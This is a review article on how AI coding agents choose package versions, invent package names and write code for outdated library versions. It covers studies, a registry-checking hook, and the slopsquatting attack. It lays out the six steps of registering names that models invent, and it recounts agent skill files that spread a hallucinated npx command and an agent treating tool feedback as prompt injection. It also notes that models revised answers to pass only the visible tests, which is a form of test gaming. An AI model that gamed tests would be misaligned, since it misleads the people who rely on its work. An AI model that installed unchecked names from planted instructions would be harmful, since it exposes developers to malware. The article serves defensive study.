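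Even so, the results differ greatly from those of the July trial, in which Claude Code wrote outdated entries in six of ten Python cases. The two experiments used different prompts and perhaps different models, so better models may not fully explain the difference. An agent that has to edit an existing `requirements.txt`, as in one of the July cases, has more reason to type a version than one that can set up the project with `uv`.

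### Why every GitHub Actions run counted as outdated

GitHub Actions runs the steps in a workflow file. A step can call an action, which is ready-made automation that somebody else maintains. For example, `uses: actions/checkout@v4` copies the project's code onto the CI machine. No command fills in the version, so both agents wrote one from memory in every run.

The `v4` in this line is a floating tag, a label that the action's maintainers move to each new release in the 4 series, so it works like the range `>=4,<5`. Because the latest release was v7.0.1, Sharma and colleagues count `v4` as outdated, as they would `pandas<3`. But a floating tag is a much smaller problem than an exact pin such as `requests==2.31.0`.

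Some GitHub workflows run with access to a project's secrets, and an attacker can steal these by submitting a pull request whose code the workflow then downloads and runs. Version 7 of the checkout action blocks the common forms of this attack by default. GitHub (2026) announced in June that it would add the same protection to all supported older series on 16 July. Workflows that use `@v4` would receive it automatically, but those pinned to an exact version or commit would not. So if an agent wrote `@v4` in the autumn, it chose an old series, but the workflow should still have received the fix.

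An action kept on an old series may still break when GitHub updates Node, the program that many actions use to run JavaScript. GitHub (2025) planned to make Node 24 the default on its CI machines in June 2026 and remove Node 20 that autumn, and a series written for Node 20 may not work on Node 24.

The agents' use of floating tags also follows a common human habit. *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) examined the history of workflow files in 47,488 popular public repositories up to August 2025. Among version updates by bots such as Dependabot, about 121,000 used a floating major tag, 120,000 a full version number, and 239,000 a commit hash, which identifies one exact state of the action's source. These figures count updates, so they may overrepresent projects that update often, but they suggest that floating tags would have been very common in models'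 training data.

GitHub's *Secure use* recommends pinning actions to a commit hash, because an attacker who takes over an action's repository can move a tag to malicious code but can't change what a hash refers to. However, a workflow pinned to a hash doesn't receive later fixes automatically, and Dependabot doesn't send vulnerability alerts for actions pinned this way, though it can still propose updates.

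The 100% figure is therefore good evidence that agents don't look up a version when no command does it for them. It is hard to interpret as a measure of risk, and it shouldn't be averaged with the figures for exact pins on old Java or Python releases.

### Lookups that failed and old versions chosen on purpose

The Maven runs show how much looking up versions matters. Opus read the release list on Maven Central before writing the manifest in 24 of 30 runs, and six runs used outdated versions. DeepSeek queried Maven Central in only 14 runs, mostly to find the version of Spring Boot, a framework for Java applications. It typed the versions of other libraries from memory. In all three runs of one task, it wrote 5.11.4 for the testing library JUnit, although the latest release was 6.1.3.

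A lookup doesn't help if the source is out of date. DeepSeek twice used Maven Central's search service, whose index wrongly listed Spring Boot 3.5.3 as the newest release. In another run, it found the latest version of the MySQL connector, 26.7.0, but chose 9.7.0 "for predictability", apparently because of the jump in numbering.

Some of the old versions were sensible choices. Both agents pinned `golang.org/x/tools`, a package of tools for Go code, to an old release because later releases need a newer version of Go than the machine had. For a Kotlin project that had to support Java 7, the agents mostly chose Kotlin 1.5.32 or 1.6.21. DeepSeek found a suitable release by building the project with older and older versions of Kotlin until one worked.

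Sharma and colleagues still count these runs as outdated. Each agent had exactly one outdated Go run per repetition, so the `golang.org/x/tools` pin may explain every Go case in the table. The agents' rates of real mistakes are therefore somewhat lower than 10% and 22%. An old version number gives a reviewer reason to ask why the agent chose it, and a comment in the manifest that names the constraint would answer the question.

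### Blocking an outdated entry before it reaches the file

YUL depends on a feature of the harness, the program that runs a model in a loop and gives it tools. Claude Code and OpenCode both let users attach their own checks, called hooks, which run every time the model tries to use a tool. The model can't skip a hook, whereas it can ignore an instruction in its prompt. YUL works as follows:

1. The agent decides that it needs a library and tries to write an entry in the manifest.
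2. Before anything reaches the disk, the harness passes the new text to YUL.
3. YUL extracts each package and looks up its latest release in the registry.
4. If an entry excludes the latest release or names a package that doesn't exist, YUL blocks the write and returns a message. For `numpy==1.26.4`, the message gives 2.5.4 as the replacement. For `pandas<3`, it gives the range `>=3.0.6,<4.0.0`. For a package that isn't in the registry, it asks for a real one without suggesting any.
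5. The model reads this message in place of the tool's normal result and tries again. YUL checks the new attempt in the same way.
6. Once every entry passes, YUL lets the harness save the file.

YUL also checks install commands that name a version. It lets through commands without one, such as `npm install react`.

In the example pull request, YUL would stop the invented package and the pin on Requests 2.31.0. It should also stop `opencv-python==4.8.0`, because an exact pin passes only if it matches the latest release, which an invented version never does.

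With YUL on, Opus first tried to write an outdated entry in 42 of 144 runs and DeepSeek in 54 of 148. (The 42 and 54 happen to match the counts without YUL.) After YUL's message, Opus ended on the latest release in 39 of those 42 runs (93%) and DeepSeek in 52 of 54 (96%). In the corrected GitHub Actions runs, the agents replaced the floating tag with the commit hash of the latest release. Those workflows are safer if someone moves the tag, but somebody now has to keep them up to date.

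In five runs, the version stayed outdated. In two Opus runs, the entry was in a part of a Cargo manifest that applies only to one type of computer, and YUL didn't read that part. In a third, Opus kept an older release for compatibility. In the last two, DeepSeek rejected the suggested version because it treated the message as a possible attack.

This suspicion appeared in DeepSeek's output in nine GitHub Actions runs and two Maven runs. The suggested releases were newer than its training data, and it sometimes treated a version missing from that data as nonexistent. In one run, its reasoning included the claims that "v7 doesn't exist" and that the message could be a prompt injection, which is text an attacker plants to make a model do something. In another, its stated reason for doubting version 2.5.252 of the H2 database was that the number "doesn't sound real". It sometimes accepted the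 suggestion after checking the commit hashes against GitHub.

Opus applied the same kind of suggestion without voicing any doubt. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the harness. Claude Code labels the message as hook feedback, and its built-in instructions tell the model to treat such feedback as though the user had written it. OpenCode returns the message as an error from the file-writing tool and doesn't mention YUL. An unexplained instruction inside a tool's output looks like a prompt injection, so DeepSeek had some reason to be wary. Its mistake was trusting its memory when it could have checked the registry.

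The researchers also told Claude Code to add a nonexistent package without checking the registry. Claude Code complied, and YUL blocked the edit.

YUL is a strong filter with gaps, according to Sharma and colleagues' own results, although they describe it as a guarantee that agents never use outdated packages. Some gaps can be fixed, such as the missing part of the Cargo format, but others can't. For example, a Python project can declare its packages in `setup.py`, which is itself a program, and YUL can't determine what the program will declare without running it.

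The 93% and 96% also measure only which version ended up in the manifest, not whether the project still worked or whether the newest release was the safest choice. With YUL on, the agents' first entry was outdated in three Go runs, and all three ended on the latest release. If these runs were again the `golang.org/x/tools` task, YUL overrode a choice the agents had made for a good reason, and the study counts this as a success.

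A gentler approach is to give the agent advice. *An AI skill for skeptical dependency management* (2026) presents a text file of guidance on packages, which Claude Code and similar agents load when they judge it relevant to the task. Advice leaves room for deliberately pinning an old version, but an agent can overlook the advice. The YUL experiment didn't test agents that were only told to look up every version, so it doesn't show how much a blocking tool adds to a good instruction.

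### What agents have added to real projects

Experiments with one-line requests may not reflect what happens in established codebases. Two studies look at pull requests to popular GitHub repositories, taken from AIDev, a collection of pull requests by five coding agents, including Claude Code, Copilot and OpenAI Codex. The pull requests date from 2025 or earlier, so they come from older models than those in the YUL experiment.

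*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examined 26,760 pull requests written by coding agents in four languages. Agents imported a library in 29.5% of them but added a new package to the manifest in only 1.3%, so they usually used what the project already had. In Python, maintainers merged 66% of the pull requests that added packages, compared with 76% of all Python pull requests by agents.

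Agents stated a version for 1,596 of the 2,128 packages they added (75%). The share was 100% in TypeScript and Go, 82% in Python and 47% in C#. Twist and Zhang regard this as good practice and contrast it with earlier research, in which models without tools mentioned versions in about 9% of discussions of libraries. But Go's manifest format requires a version, and `npm install` writes one automatically, so the 100% figures may be due more to the tools than to the agents.

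The study also does not check whether the stated versions exist or are current. Its example of a dependency with a version is `numpy==2.79`, which NumPy has never released. In PinTrace, giving the package name without a version was often the better choice.

In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) checked the versions in agents' pull requests against a vulnerability database, across seven ecosystems, and compared them with those in human pull requests from the same collection. They counted a version as vulnerable only if the flaw was already public when the pull request was opened.

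| Measure | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 6,618 |
| Packages added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Of these, vulnerable versions | 924 (2.5%) | 659 (1.6%) |
| Vulnerable versions for which a fixed release already existed | 87% | 83% |
| Vulnerable versions whose repair needs a new major version | 340 (36.8%) | 85 (12.9%) |
| Changes that fixed a vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |

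Agents picked vulnerable versions about one and a half times as often as humans, but both rates were low, and far below those in PinTrace, which sampled only libraries with known vulnerabilities. In most cases, a patched release was already available when the agent or human chose the vulnerable one.

Agents and humans differ more in how hard their vulnerable versions are to fix. For 40% of the humans' vulnerable versions, the nearest fix was a release numbered as a patch, compared with 20% for agents. Agents were also almost three times as likely as humans to need a new major version, which may force changes to the code. This would fit with agents typing old version numbers from memory, since an old release is more likely to belong to a series that no longer receives fixes, but the study can't confirm this because it doesn't record how the agents chose their versions. The repair figures also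 include the 13% of the agents' vulnerable versions that had no fixed release at the time.

Singla and colleagues also subtract the vulnerabilities introduced from those fixed, which gives −98 for agents and +1,316 for humans. This comparison is weak because the two groups were probably doing different work. The human pull requests added or updated about six packages each, the agents' about one, and updating old packages fixes many flaws. Humans still introduced more vulnerable versions per pull request than agents did, about ten per hundred compared with three. The researchers treat the human figures as context because they don't know whether the tasks were similar.

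The two studies also differ on how often agents add packages. Singla and colleagues counted about 24,000 additions, or 45% of the agents' 53,277 dependency changes. That is more than ten times the number Twist and Zhang found in largely the same pull requests. The extra ecosystems explain some of the gap but probably not all of it. Twist and Zhang found new packages in only 9 of 7,480 TypeScript pull requests, which seems too few for a language whose projects rely heavily on npm. They searched the changed lines for text patterns, which may have missed many additions, so their 1.3% is probably too low.

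### Reading a version range

An agent that looks up the latest release may still have to decide whether a version fits a range. *SemVerBench* tests this skill without tools. One of its questions is whether version 1.0.5 satisfies the range `>1` in Cargo.

In Cargo, `>1` means `>=2.0.0`, because the incomplete number `1` stands for the whole 1.x series. Version 1.0.5 therefore doesn't match, but the models commonly answered that it does. Their answer would be right if `>1` meant "newer than 1.0.0", which is the natural way to read it. An agent that made this mistake while writing a manifest could use `>1` to ask for any version after 1.0.0 and get version 2, with its breaking changes.

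On Cargo questions of this type, all six models scored about 60%, barely above the 56% they would have got by always giving the more common answer. Across all 240 questions, scores ranged from 80% for GPT-4o to 91% for Claude Opus 4.6. Python treats missing parts of a version as zeros, so version 2 satisfies `==2.0.*`. GPT-5.1 got all 26 questions on this and a related rule wrong, while Claude Opus 4.6 got them all right.

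These scores overstate how often models would misread ranges in practice, because three quarters of the questions came from models asked to propose difficult ones. The researchers also didn't check whether any mistake led to a broken or vulnerable program. When an agent runs the package manager, the resolver applies the rules correctly even if the model has misread the range.

How well each remedy worked helps explain the errors. When the researchers put the relevant rule in the prompt, scores rose to between 91% and 100%. Asking the models to rewrite the range as explicit limits before answering made almost no difference, presumably because they made the same mistake while rewriting it. With a tool that ran the official resolver, every model scored 99% or 100%. Only 2 of 1,440 responses gave the wrong answer after the model had called the tool and received the right one.

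## Invented package names and the attackers who register them

An invented version usually causes a failed installation at worst, because only the people who control a package can publish new versions of it. Only the OpenCV team, for example, could release `opencv-python` 4.8.0. But an invented package name is usually unclaimed, so anyone can register it, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads.

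Attackers sometimes publish through a real package that someone else controls, as they did with the two npm releases that stole cryptocurrency. In October, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reported a weakness in the system that lets automated workflows publish to npm. But an attacker needs a flaw or a stolen account to publish this way, whereas registering an unclaimed name takes only an email address.

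Registries also prevent attackers from registering some invented names. On npm, only the owner of a scope (the part before the slash in a name such as `@ember/service`) can publish under it. PyPI has a list of prohibited names, and NuGet reserves prefixes such as "Microsoft".

### How the attack works

Registering names that models invent is called slopsquatting. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits the word to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. It combines "slop", a word for careless AI output, with typosquatting, the older trick of registering misspellings of popular package names. The attack has six steps:

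1. The attacker asks one or more models a large number of programming questions and notes the package names that aren't in the registry.
2. The attacker uploads a malicious package under one of those names.
3. A developer asks the same model, or a similar one, a related question.
4. The model gives the same name.
5. The developer or a coding agent installs the package, and the package manager downloads it like any other.
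6. The attacker's code runs on the developer's machine, either during installation or when the program first imports the package.

Registering an invented name also removes the installation error that would have exposed the mistake, and YUL's check for missing packages no longer catches the name. So the invented names that reach review are disproportionately registered ones.

A registry search can mislead even without an attacker. In September, Schipper looked up four package names that a research paper had given as examples of names invented by models, and found all four on PyPI (*Slopsquatting*, 2026). One of them, `tabula`, is a tool for formatting text tables that was last updated in 2012. A developer who wants to extract tables from PDF files needs `tabula-py`.

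### The 2024 baseline

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024, presented at USENIX Security in 2025) reports the first large measurement of invented package names. The researchers used 16 models to generate 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript, with prompts drawn from Stack Overflow questions and descriptions of popular packages. For each sample, they collected any install commands and asked the model twice which packages the task needed. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from a January 2024 list of all PyPI or npm packages.

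The three commercial models, all from OpenAI, invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and the open models invented 21.7%. Together, the models produced 205,474 different invented names.

An attacker who registers an invented package name needs a model to produce that name again. To test how often names recur, the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. An attacker can therefore find names that recur reliably by repeating prompts. However, 81% of the invented names came from only one of the 16 models, so most would have worked only against users of the model that invented them.

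Most of the names were not simple misspellings. Only 13% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real package's name, while almost half differed by six or more. Confusion between languages was another source of error, since 9% of the invented Python names were real JavaScript packages.

### Five newer models

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, independent researcher Aleksandr Churilov ran the same prompts on five newer models in April 2026 and got 199,840 answers. The figures below come from the November 2026 version of the paper, which replaced all the earlier results.

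| Model | Invented share of all packages named | Python | JavaScript | Answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 4.4% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 5.1% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 5.6% | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 5.5% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 6.0% | 2.7% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest share of invented packages but the lowest share of answers containing one. This is mainly because it gave no usable code for 32% of the prompts. Churilov ran it with minimal reasoning to save money, which may have affected both figures.

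The earlier versions of the paper gave rates about a quarter higher, largely because they counted correct imports as invented packages when the import name differs from the package name, as `cv2` does. Churilov now excludes such a name if a published table links it to a real package and the model never wrote an install command with it. A name that appears in an install command still counts as invented, because the command would download whatever somebody had registered under that name.

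The other main correction accounts for when each package was created. The earlier versions used package lists from 2025, so a package published between then and April 2026 looked invented. Churilov now queries the live registries and compares each package's creation date with the time of the model's answer. A name registered after the answer still counts as invented, because it was unregistered when the model wrote it.

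For Claude Haiku 4.5, these and some smaller corrections reduced the count of invented mentions from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 mentions removed, 189 were import names, 51 were packages that already existed, and 44 were names that no registry would accept. The corrected count may be slightly too high, because the table of import names covers only about 1,157 common ones.

Churilov concludes that the newer models are level with the best commercial models of 2024 and that open models have caught up. The comparison is inexact because Spracklen and colleagues asked the models to list packages, while Churilov took names from import statements and install commands in the answers. The conclusion about open models also depends on one model, DeepSeek V3.2, which is far larger than the open models in the 2024 study. The models couldn't query a registry, so the rates don't apply to agents that look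 packages up.

### Names that all five models invent

All five models invented the same 104 package names. These are less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but account for 42% of the times a model wrote an invented name. An attacker who registered a few of them could reach users of models from four companies. A second model asked to review the code might also accept the same name as plausible.

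Churilov suggests two reasons for the overlap. Models from different companies learn from many of the same tutorials, some of which refer to a package by an informal name. The models also extend naming conventions too far. For example, Ember, a JavaScript framework, has modules with names like `@ember/service` that programs can import but nobody can install separately.

Attackers can register only some of the 104 names. Four are in Ember's own npm scope, and the security company Socket judged that outsiders could register the other 12 npm names. PyPI's security team said its rules left only 41 names on an earlier version of the list open to registration. The list has changed since, so the current number is unknown.

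More than half of the shared names (54) differ from a real package's name by one character. Typosquatting checks might therefore catch many of them, though they would have missed most of the names in the 2024 study.

### Getting models to invent fewer names

Spracklen and colleagues tested several remedies on two open models, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and CodeLlama 7B. Retraining on answers with the invented packages removed worked best, reducing DeepSeek's rate of invented packages from 16.1% to 2.7%. But it also cut the share of programming problems the model solved from 51% to 25%. Adding the names of relevant real packages to the prompt, a form of retrieval, lowered DeepSeek's rate only to 12.2% but lowered CodeLlama's from 26.3% to 13.4%.

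*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, August 2026) compares seven defenses against invented package names that don't require retraining. Eight small open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, had to list useful packages for 1,000 tasks in each of four languages. The table gives the average share of invented names across the eight models for the four methods that helped overall.

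| Method | Python | JavaScript | Ruby | Rust | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 23.4% | 35.1% | 38.2% | 29.7% |
| Retrieval | 11.5% | 36.1% | 11.7% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Greedy decoding | 19.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% | 34.7% | 25.6% |
| Self-Refine | 19.0% | 18.1% | 31.9% | 33.4% | 25.6% |
| Nudging | 18.9% | 18.5% | 33.0% | 35.7% | 26.5% |

Retrieval adds registry information about five packages to the prompt. In greedy decoding, the model always writes the most probable next piece of text instead of choosing partly at random. In Self-Refine, the model criticises and revises its own answer up to five times. In Nudging, another small model takes over wherever the first model's uncertainty is high. The other three methods adjust the model's word probabilities by comparing them with those of a weaker model or of the model's own earlier layers. None of these three lowered the rate on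 average.

Retrieval had the lowest average in three of the languages but made JavaScript much worse. The researchers suspect a problem with their npm index or its settings, so the result may reflect their setup more than JavaScript itself. Either way, retrieval gave the models registry data without checking their answers. They could still write names that were not among the five suggestions, and nothing rejected those names afterwards.

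Djire and colleagues also correct the mistake of counting standard library modules as invented packages. Modules such as `math` come with Python but have no page on PyPI. Counting them as invented would have raised the Python rates by 2.8 to 9.4 percentage points, depending on the method. The researchers say earlier studies overstated their rates by up to 9.4 points, but they measured this only on their own models' answers. Churilov looked for the same mistake in the five newer models' results and found none.

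Finally, the researchers wrote prompts that told the models to install and use a package that doesn't exist. Without a defence, the average rate of invented names in Python rose to 73%. Retrieval reduced it to 38% and Self-Refine to 53%, while greedy decoding made little difference. A model that repeats a name from its prompt hasn't really invented it, so this test mostly measures how often models follow a bad instruction. That matters for agents, which follow written instructions from many sources.

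The results vary with the model. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports a similar test of a coding model that runs locally, using ten prompts that each named a nonexistent package. The model used the given name only once. It used real packages instead six times and a similar name three times. The researchers counted at least two of those three names as invented too. Ten prompts are too few to give a reliable rate.

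### How many invented names get registered

In November 2026, roughly six months after the experiment, Churilov checked the registries and found 25 of the 2,282 names (1.1%) newly registered. At least one contained malware, which npm had already removed, and two others were empty. Churilov didn't inspect the other 22 packages. Some may be attacks, but researchers and defenders also register names to keep them from attackers, and developers may choose one by coincidence.

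Churilov uploaded the list of shared names by mistake, so it had been public for most of this time. This made it possible to test whether publishing such names helps attackers. Somebody registered one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% of each group. The test was small, and one archived copy of the list had only 20 downloads, so a widely read list could still help attackers.

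The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. Churilov calls these names natural targets for slopsquatting. That may be true of the ten on PyPI, if PyPI allows anyone to reuse them. But npm has put placeholders under the other 13, and Socket considered a name with such a placeholder safe from attackers. A malware history also doesn't show that the original attackers got the name from a model, since they may have been counting on human typing errors.

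### Demonstrations with harmless packages

The best-known test of the attack took place between December 2023 and March 2024. Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, noticed that models often told people to install `huggingface-cli`, a package that didn't exist. The real tool of that name comes with the `huggingface_hub` package. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Lanyado describes registering the name and uploading an empty package. It got more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and installation instructions for one of Alibaba's research projects included it. Lanyado also uploaded a package with a nonsense name to estimate how many downloads came from automatic scanners.

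Lanyado's test showed that a package under an invented name can get thousands of downloads. Aikido, a security company, says that Lanyado "proved this strategy works", but the test doesn't show how many people got the name from a model. Anyone who knew the tool as `huggingface-cli` could have guessed that the package had the same name. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* puts the downloads at more than 15,000 and also notes that their origin is unclear.

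*Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, by Aikido researcher Charlie Eriksen, traces the invented package name `react-codeshift` to a single change to a GitHub repository in October 2025. The change added 47 agent skills (instruction files for coding agents), all written by a language model. At least two of them included instructions to run `npx react-codeshift`. The `npx` command downloads an npm package and runs it in one step. The name seems to combine two real tools for rewriting code, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`.

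By January 2026, the instruction was in 237 repositories. Most were direct copies of the original, and one user had put it in more than 30 projects. None was a major project. Eriksen then registered the name with an empty package to keep attackers from taking it.

The package had about 74 downloads on the first day, mostly from scanners and registry mirrors, and then one to four a day. Eriksen attributes the later downloads to agents following the skill files, since downloads of unused packages normally drop to zero. That is plausible, but download counts don't identify who is downloading, and Eriksen shows only five days of them. The copying is better documented, and it means that an agent that never invents package names may still install an invented package by following an instruction another model wrote.

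In July, Kovacs (2026) reported in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* that researchers had used a similar technique to run their own code through popular AI assistants. This was also a demonstration, not a criminal attack.

### Malware with names a model might invent

Criminals have uploaded malicious packages with names that look like model inventions, but it is hard to tell where the names came from. The security company Koi says that the people behind PhantomRaven, a group of malicious npm packages, deliberately used names that models invent. Some of these are the names of real packages with the usual prefix, such as `eslint-plugin-`, left off, a mistake that both models and people typing from memory make.

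The evidence of slopsquatting is weaker for a larger campaign in August 2026. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* describes more than 700 packages that appeared on npm within 48 hours. Despite the title, the article says only that the names "appear" to be slopsquatted or randomly generated. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* covers the same campaign and doesn't mention names invented by models. It describes automatically generated names that combine recurring terms such as `bigops` and `bnpl` with other words. This suggests the attacker generated names in bulk instead of collecting them from a model's answers.

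Importing one of these malicious packages downloaded a second program for Windows, macOS or Linux and started it in the background. OpenSourceMalware points out that blocking npm's installation scripts, a common precaution, would not have stopped this, because the code could run when the package was imported.

None of these accounts identifies anyone who installed malware because a model had invented the package's name. The closest documented case is in Churilov's study, where someone registered a malicious package under a name that a model had previously suggested. It is unknown whether the attacker got the name from a model or whether anyone installed the package.

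## Code written for a different version of the library

Even when a manifest lists only real packages in their current versions, the program can fail because the model wrote the code for a different version. Most of the code that models learn from was written for older releases.

### Five ways a call can fail to match the library

The table uses pandas to show five kinds of mismatch. The first four calls worked under pandas 2, and pandas' *What’s new in 3.0.0 (January 21, 2026)* (2026) lists the changes that broke them.

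| Kind of mismatch | Code | Result under pandas 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Removed function | `prices.applymap(round)` | Error |
| Renamed parameter | `prices.rolling(7).quantile(quantile=0.5)` | Error, because the parameter is now `q` |
| Changed default | `sales.groupby("size").sum()` | May leave out sizes with no sales |
| Changed behaviour | `pd.to_datetime(dates).astype("int64")` | Numbers 1,000 times smaller |
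| Function that never existed | `prices.remove_duplicates()` | Error in every version |

The errors are easy to fix once they appear. `applymap` is now `map`, and the invented function should be `drop_duplicates`. But Python raises these errors only when it runs the faulty line, so a call in a rarely used part of a program can stay broken for months.

The changed default and the changed behaviour raise no error. If `size` is a categorical column (one with a fixed list of allowed values), pandas 2 includes a row for every size on the list, while pandas 3 includes only the sizes that occur in the data. A report can therefore lose a row without anyone noticing. In the date example, pandas used to count nanoseconds since 1970 and now usually counts microseconds, so a program that divides by a billion to get seconds will turn 22 March 2024 into 20 January 1970.

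Library maintainers usually deprecate a function before they remove it, so that it still works but prints a warning. The pandas team recommends upgrading to version 2.3 and clearing all warnings before moving to 3.0. An agent that starts a new project on pandas 3 skips that stage, so code in the old style never triggers those warnings. Code can also be written for a newer version than the one installed. For example, `pd.col`, which pandas 3.0 introduced, fails on a machine that still has pandas 2.

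### The pandas line in the example pull request

The example pull request uses this line to set negative stock figures to zero:

```
products["stock"][products["stock"] < 0] = 0
```

Python first fetches the column with `products["stock"]`, then writes zeros into it. Under pandas 2, the fetched column normally shared its memory with the table, so writing the zeros also changed the table. Under pandas 3, the fetched column behaves as a separate copy, which Python discards after writing to it. If the stock figures are 5, −2 and 7, the script saves 5, 0 and 7 under pandas 2, but 5, −2 and 7 under pandas 3.

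This pattern is called chained assignment, and pandas' *Migration Guides* state that it "will never work" in version 3. The line triggers a `ChainedAssignmentError`, which is a warning despite its name, so the script finishes normally. An agent that runs the script and reads the output may well notice the warning and fix the line. But a test suite normally passes despite warnings, and few people read the log of a script that runs every night.

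The fix is to select the rows and the column in one step, which works under both versions:

```
products.loc[products["stock"] < 0, "stock"] = 0
```

A similar mistake gives no warning:

```
stock = products["stock"]
stock[stock < 0] = 0
```

Under pandas 3, this changes `stock` but not `products`. pandas can't detect the mistake, because a programmer may want to change only the copy.

The old line was never fully reliable. The pandas release announcement describes its effect as unpredictable, since only some selections shared memory with the table. Before the change, pandas' *What’s new in 2.3.0 (June 4, 2025)* (2025) announced that chained assignment would stop working.

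The range in the manifest, `pandas>=2`, makes the fault harder to find. pandas 3 requires Python 3.11 or later, so a developer with Python 3.10 gets pandas 2 and a working script, while a server with a newer Python gets pandas 3 and a faulty script. The range `pandas<3` would have been safe for this code, but YUL would reject it in favour of a range for pandas 3, which would break the script.

### Benchmarks of version-specific code

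*LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models call deprecated functions. The researchers collected 28,125 Python functions that called either a deprecated library function or its replacement, cut each one off just before the call, and had seven models write the next line. The models used deprecated functions 25% to 38% of the time, according to a summary in *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Those models, such as GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama, are long out of date. The results also depended heavily on whether the surrounding code was old or new in style, and that finding may have lasted better. An agent that edits an old codebase gets a lot of old-style code in its prompt.

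Human developers are also slow to update outdated calls. The 2024 paper cites a study by McDonnell and colleagues in which developers eventually updated only 22% of them.

*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can write code for a specified library version. In each of its 328 tasks, the model must complete a function using a particular version of one of 26 Python libraries. The researchers then run the function against hidden tests with that version installed. They chose releases from 2014 to 2023 so that most models would have seen them in training. The difficulty is therefore keeping known versions apart rather than learning a new one.

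| Model | First attempt | After seeing a test error | With documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 61.3% | 56.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 65.9% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 63.4% | 58.5% |
| Grok 3 | 48.2% | 67.1% | 54.3% |

For the middle column, the researchers gave the model the error from one visible test and let it revise its failed answers. This helped more than documentation did. But some of the revisions fixed only what the visible test checked, and the models improved more on the visible tests than on the hidden ones. GPT-4.1-mini's score rose from 50% to 79% on the visible tests and from 44% to 68% on the hidden tests, so the gap grew from 6 to 11 points.

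Models did best on changes in behaviour (55% to 65% on the first attempt) and worst on newly added features (25% to 50%). Behaviour changes may be harder to catch in practice than in the benchmark, which states the version and has tests written for each change.

The scores probably overstate how much code would break. Some wrong answers must be ordinary programming mistakes, and some tests reject code that may still run. In one task, GPT-4o-mini used the deprecated parameter `bw` in the plotting library Seaborn, and the test failed the answer for that reason alone. The models tested are from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published scores for 2026 models. Older benchmarks such as VersiCode are weaker evidence because, as Misra and colleagues note, they mostly compare the text of an answer with a reference and don't run the code.

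Ashik and colleagues tested 11 models on 270 changes to Python libraries that came after the models' training, in releases after December 2023. They gave the models a short description of each change. About 75% of the answers tried to use the new API, and 43% of those ran, so about a third of all answers did both. With full documentation, the share that ran rose to 66%. The most common error at that stage was wrong parameters. Asking the models to reason first or check their answers added about 11 percentage points.

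The paper came out in April 2026 but mostly tests small, old models, including CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini. It shows that a model can write the call incorrectly even with the right documentation in its prompt, though current models probably do this much less. Research on the problem has continued, and *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (September 2026) proposes a way to remove knowledge of deprecated functions from models.

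### What 2026 agents do when an upgrade breaks the code

The best recent evidence comes from agents that had to upgrade a library and adapt a whole project to it. Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Update from Hell*, built a benchmark called DEPBENCH from pull requests in which a bot such as Dependabot had raised a version and a person then had to change the code. They started with 4,660 pull requests and kept 203 that passed four checks:

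1. The original project passes its tests.
2. With the new library version and the updated tests, but without the person's repair, it fails.
3. With the repair added, it passes.
4. With the repair and the updated tests but the old library version, it fails.

The last check excludes tasks that an agent could solve without upgrading. The agent received the original project and an instruction to upgrade. The researchers hid the repair and the updated tests, and blocked the project's own web pages. Each combination of model and harness had one attempt per task.

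| Model | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot CLI | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 34.5% | 48.8% | 49.3% | 39.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 41.4% | – | 43.3% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28.1% | – | 28.1% | 26.1% |

The harness mattered a lot for GPT-5.5, which solved 70 tasks in Claude Code and 100 in Copilot CLI. Of the 203 tasks, 65 were not solved by any combination of model and harness.

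These rates don't apply to ordinary upgrades, many of which need no code changes, because the researchers selected only upgrades that had broken something. The best agents available could probably have done better, since the researchers tested GPT-5.5 even though they had access to the newer GPT-6 Astra, which they used to help classify the failures.

The agents mostly worked by reading the installed library's source and running tests. Copilot CLI with GPT-5.5 looked up documentation in 18 runs and Codex with the same model in 97, yet they solved almost the same number of tasks, so looking it up wasn't essential. Still, Copilot CLI solved about 15 more tasks and Codex six more when given written instructions to consult migration guides, update every affected file and test the changes.

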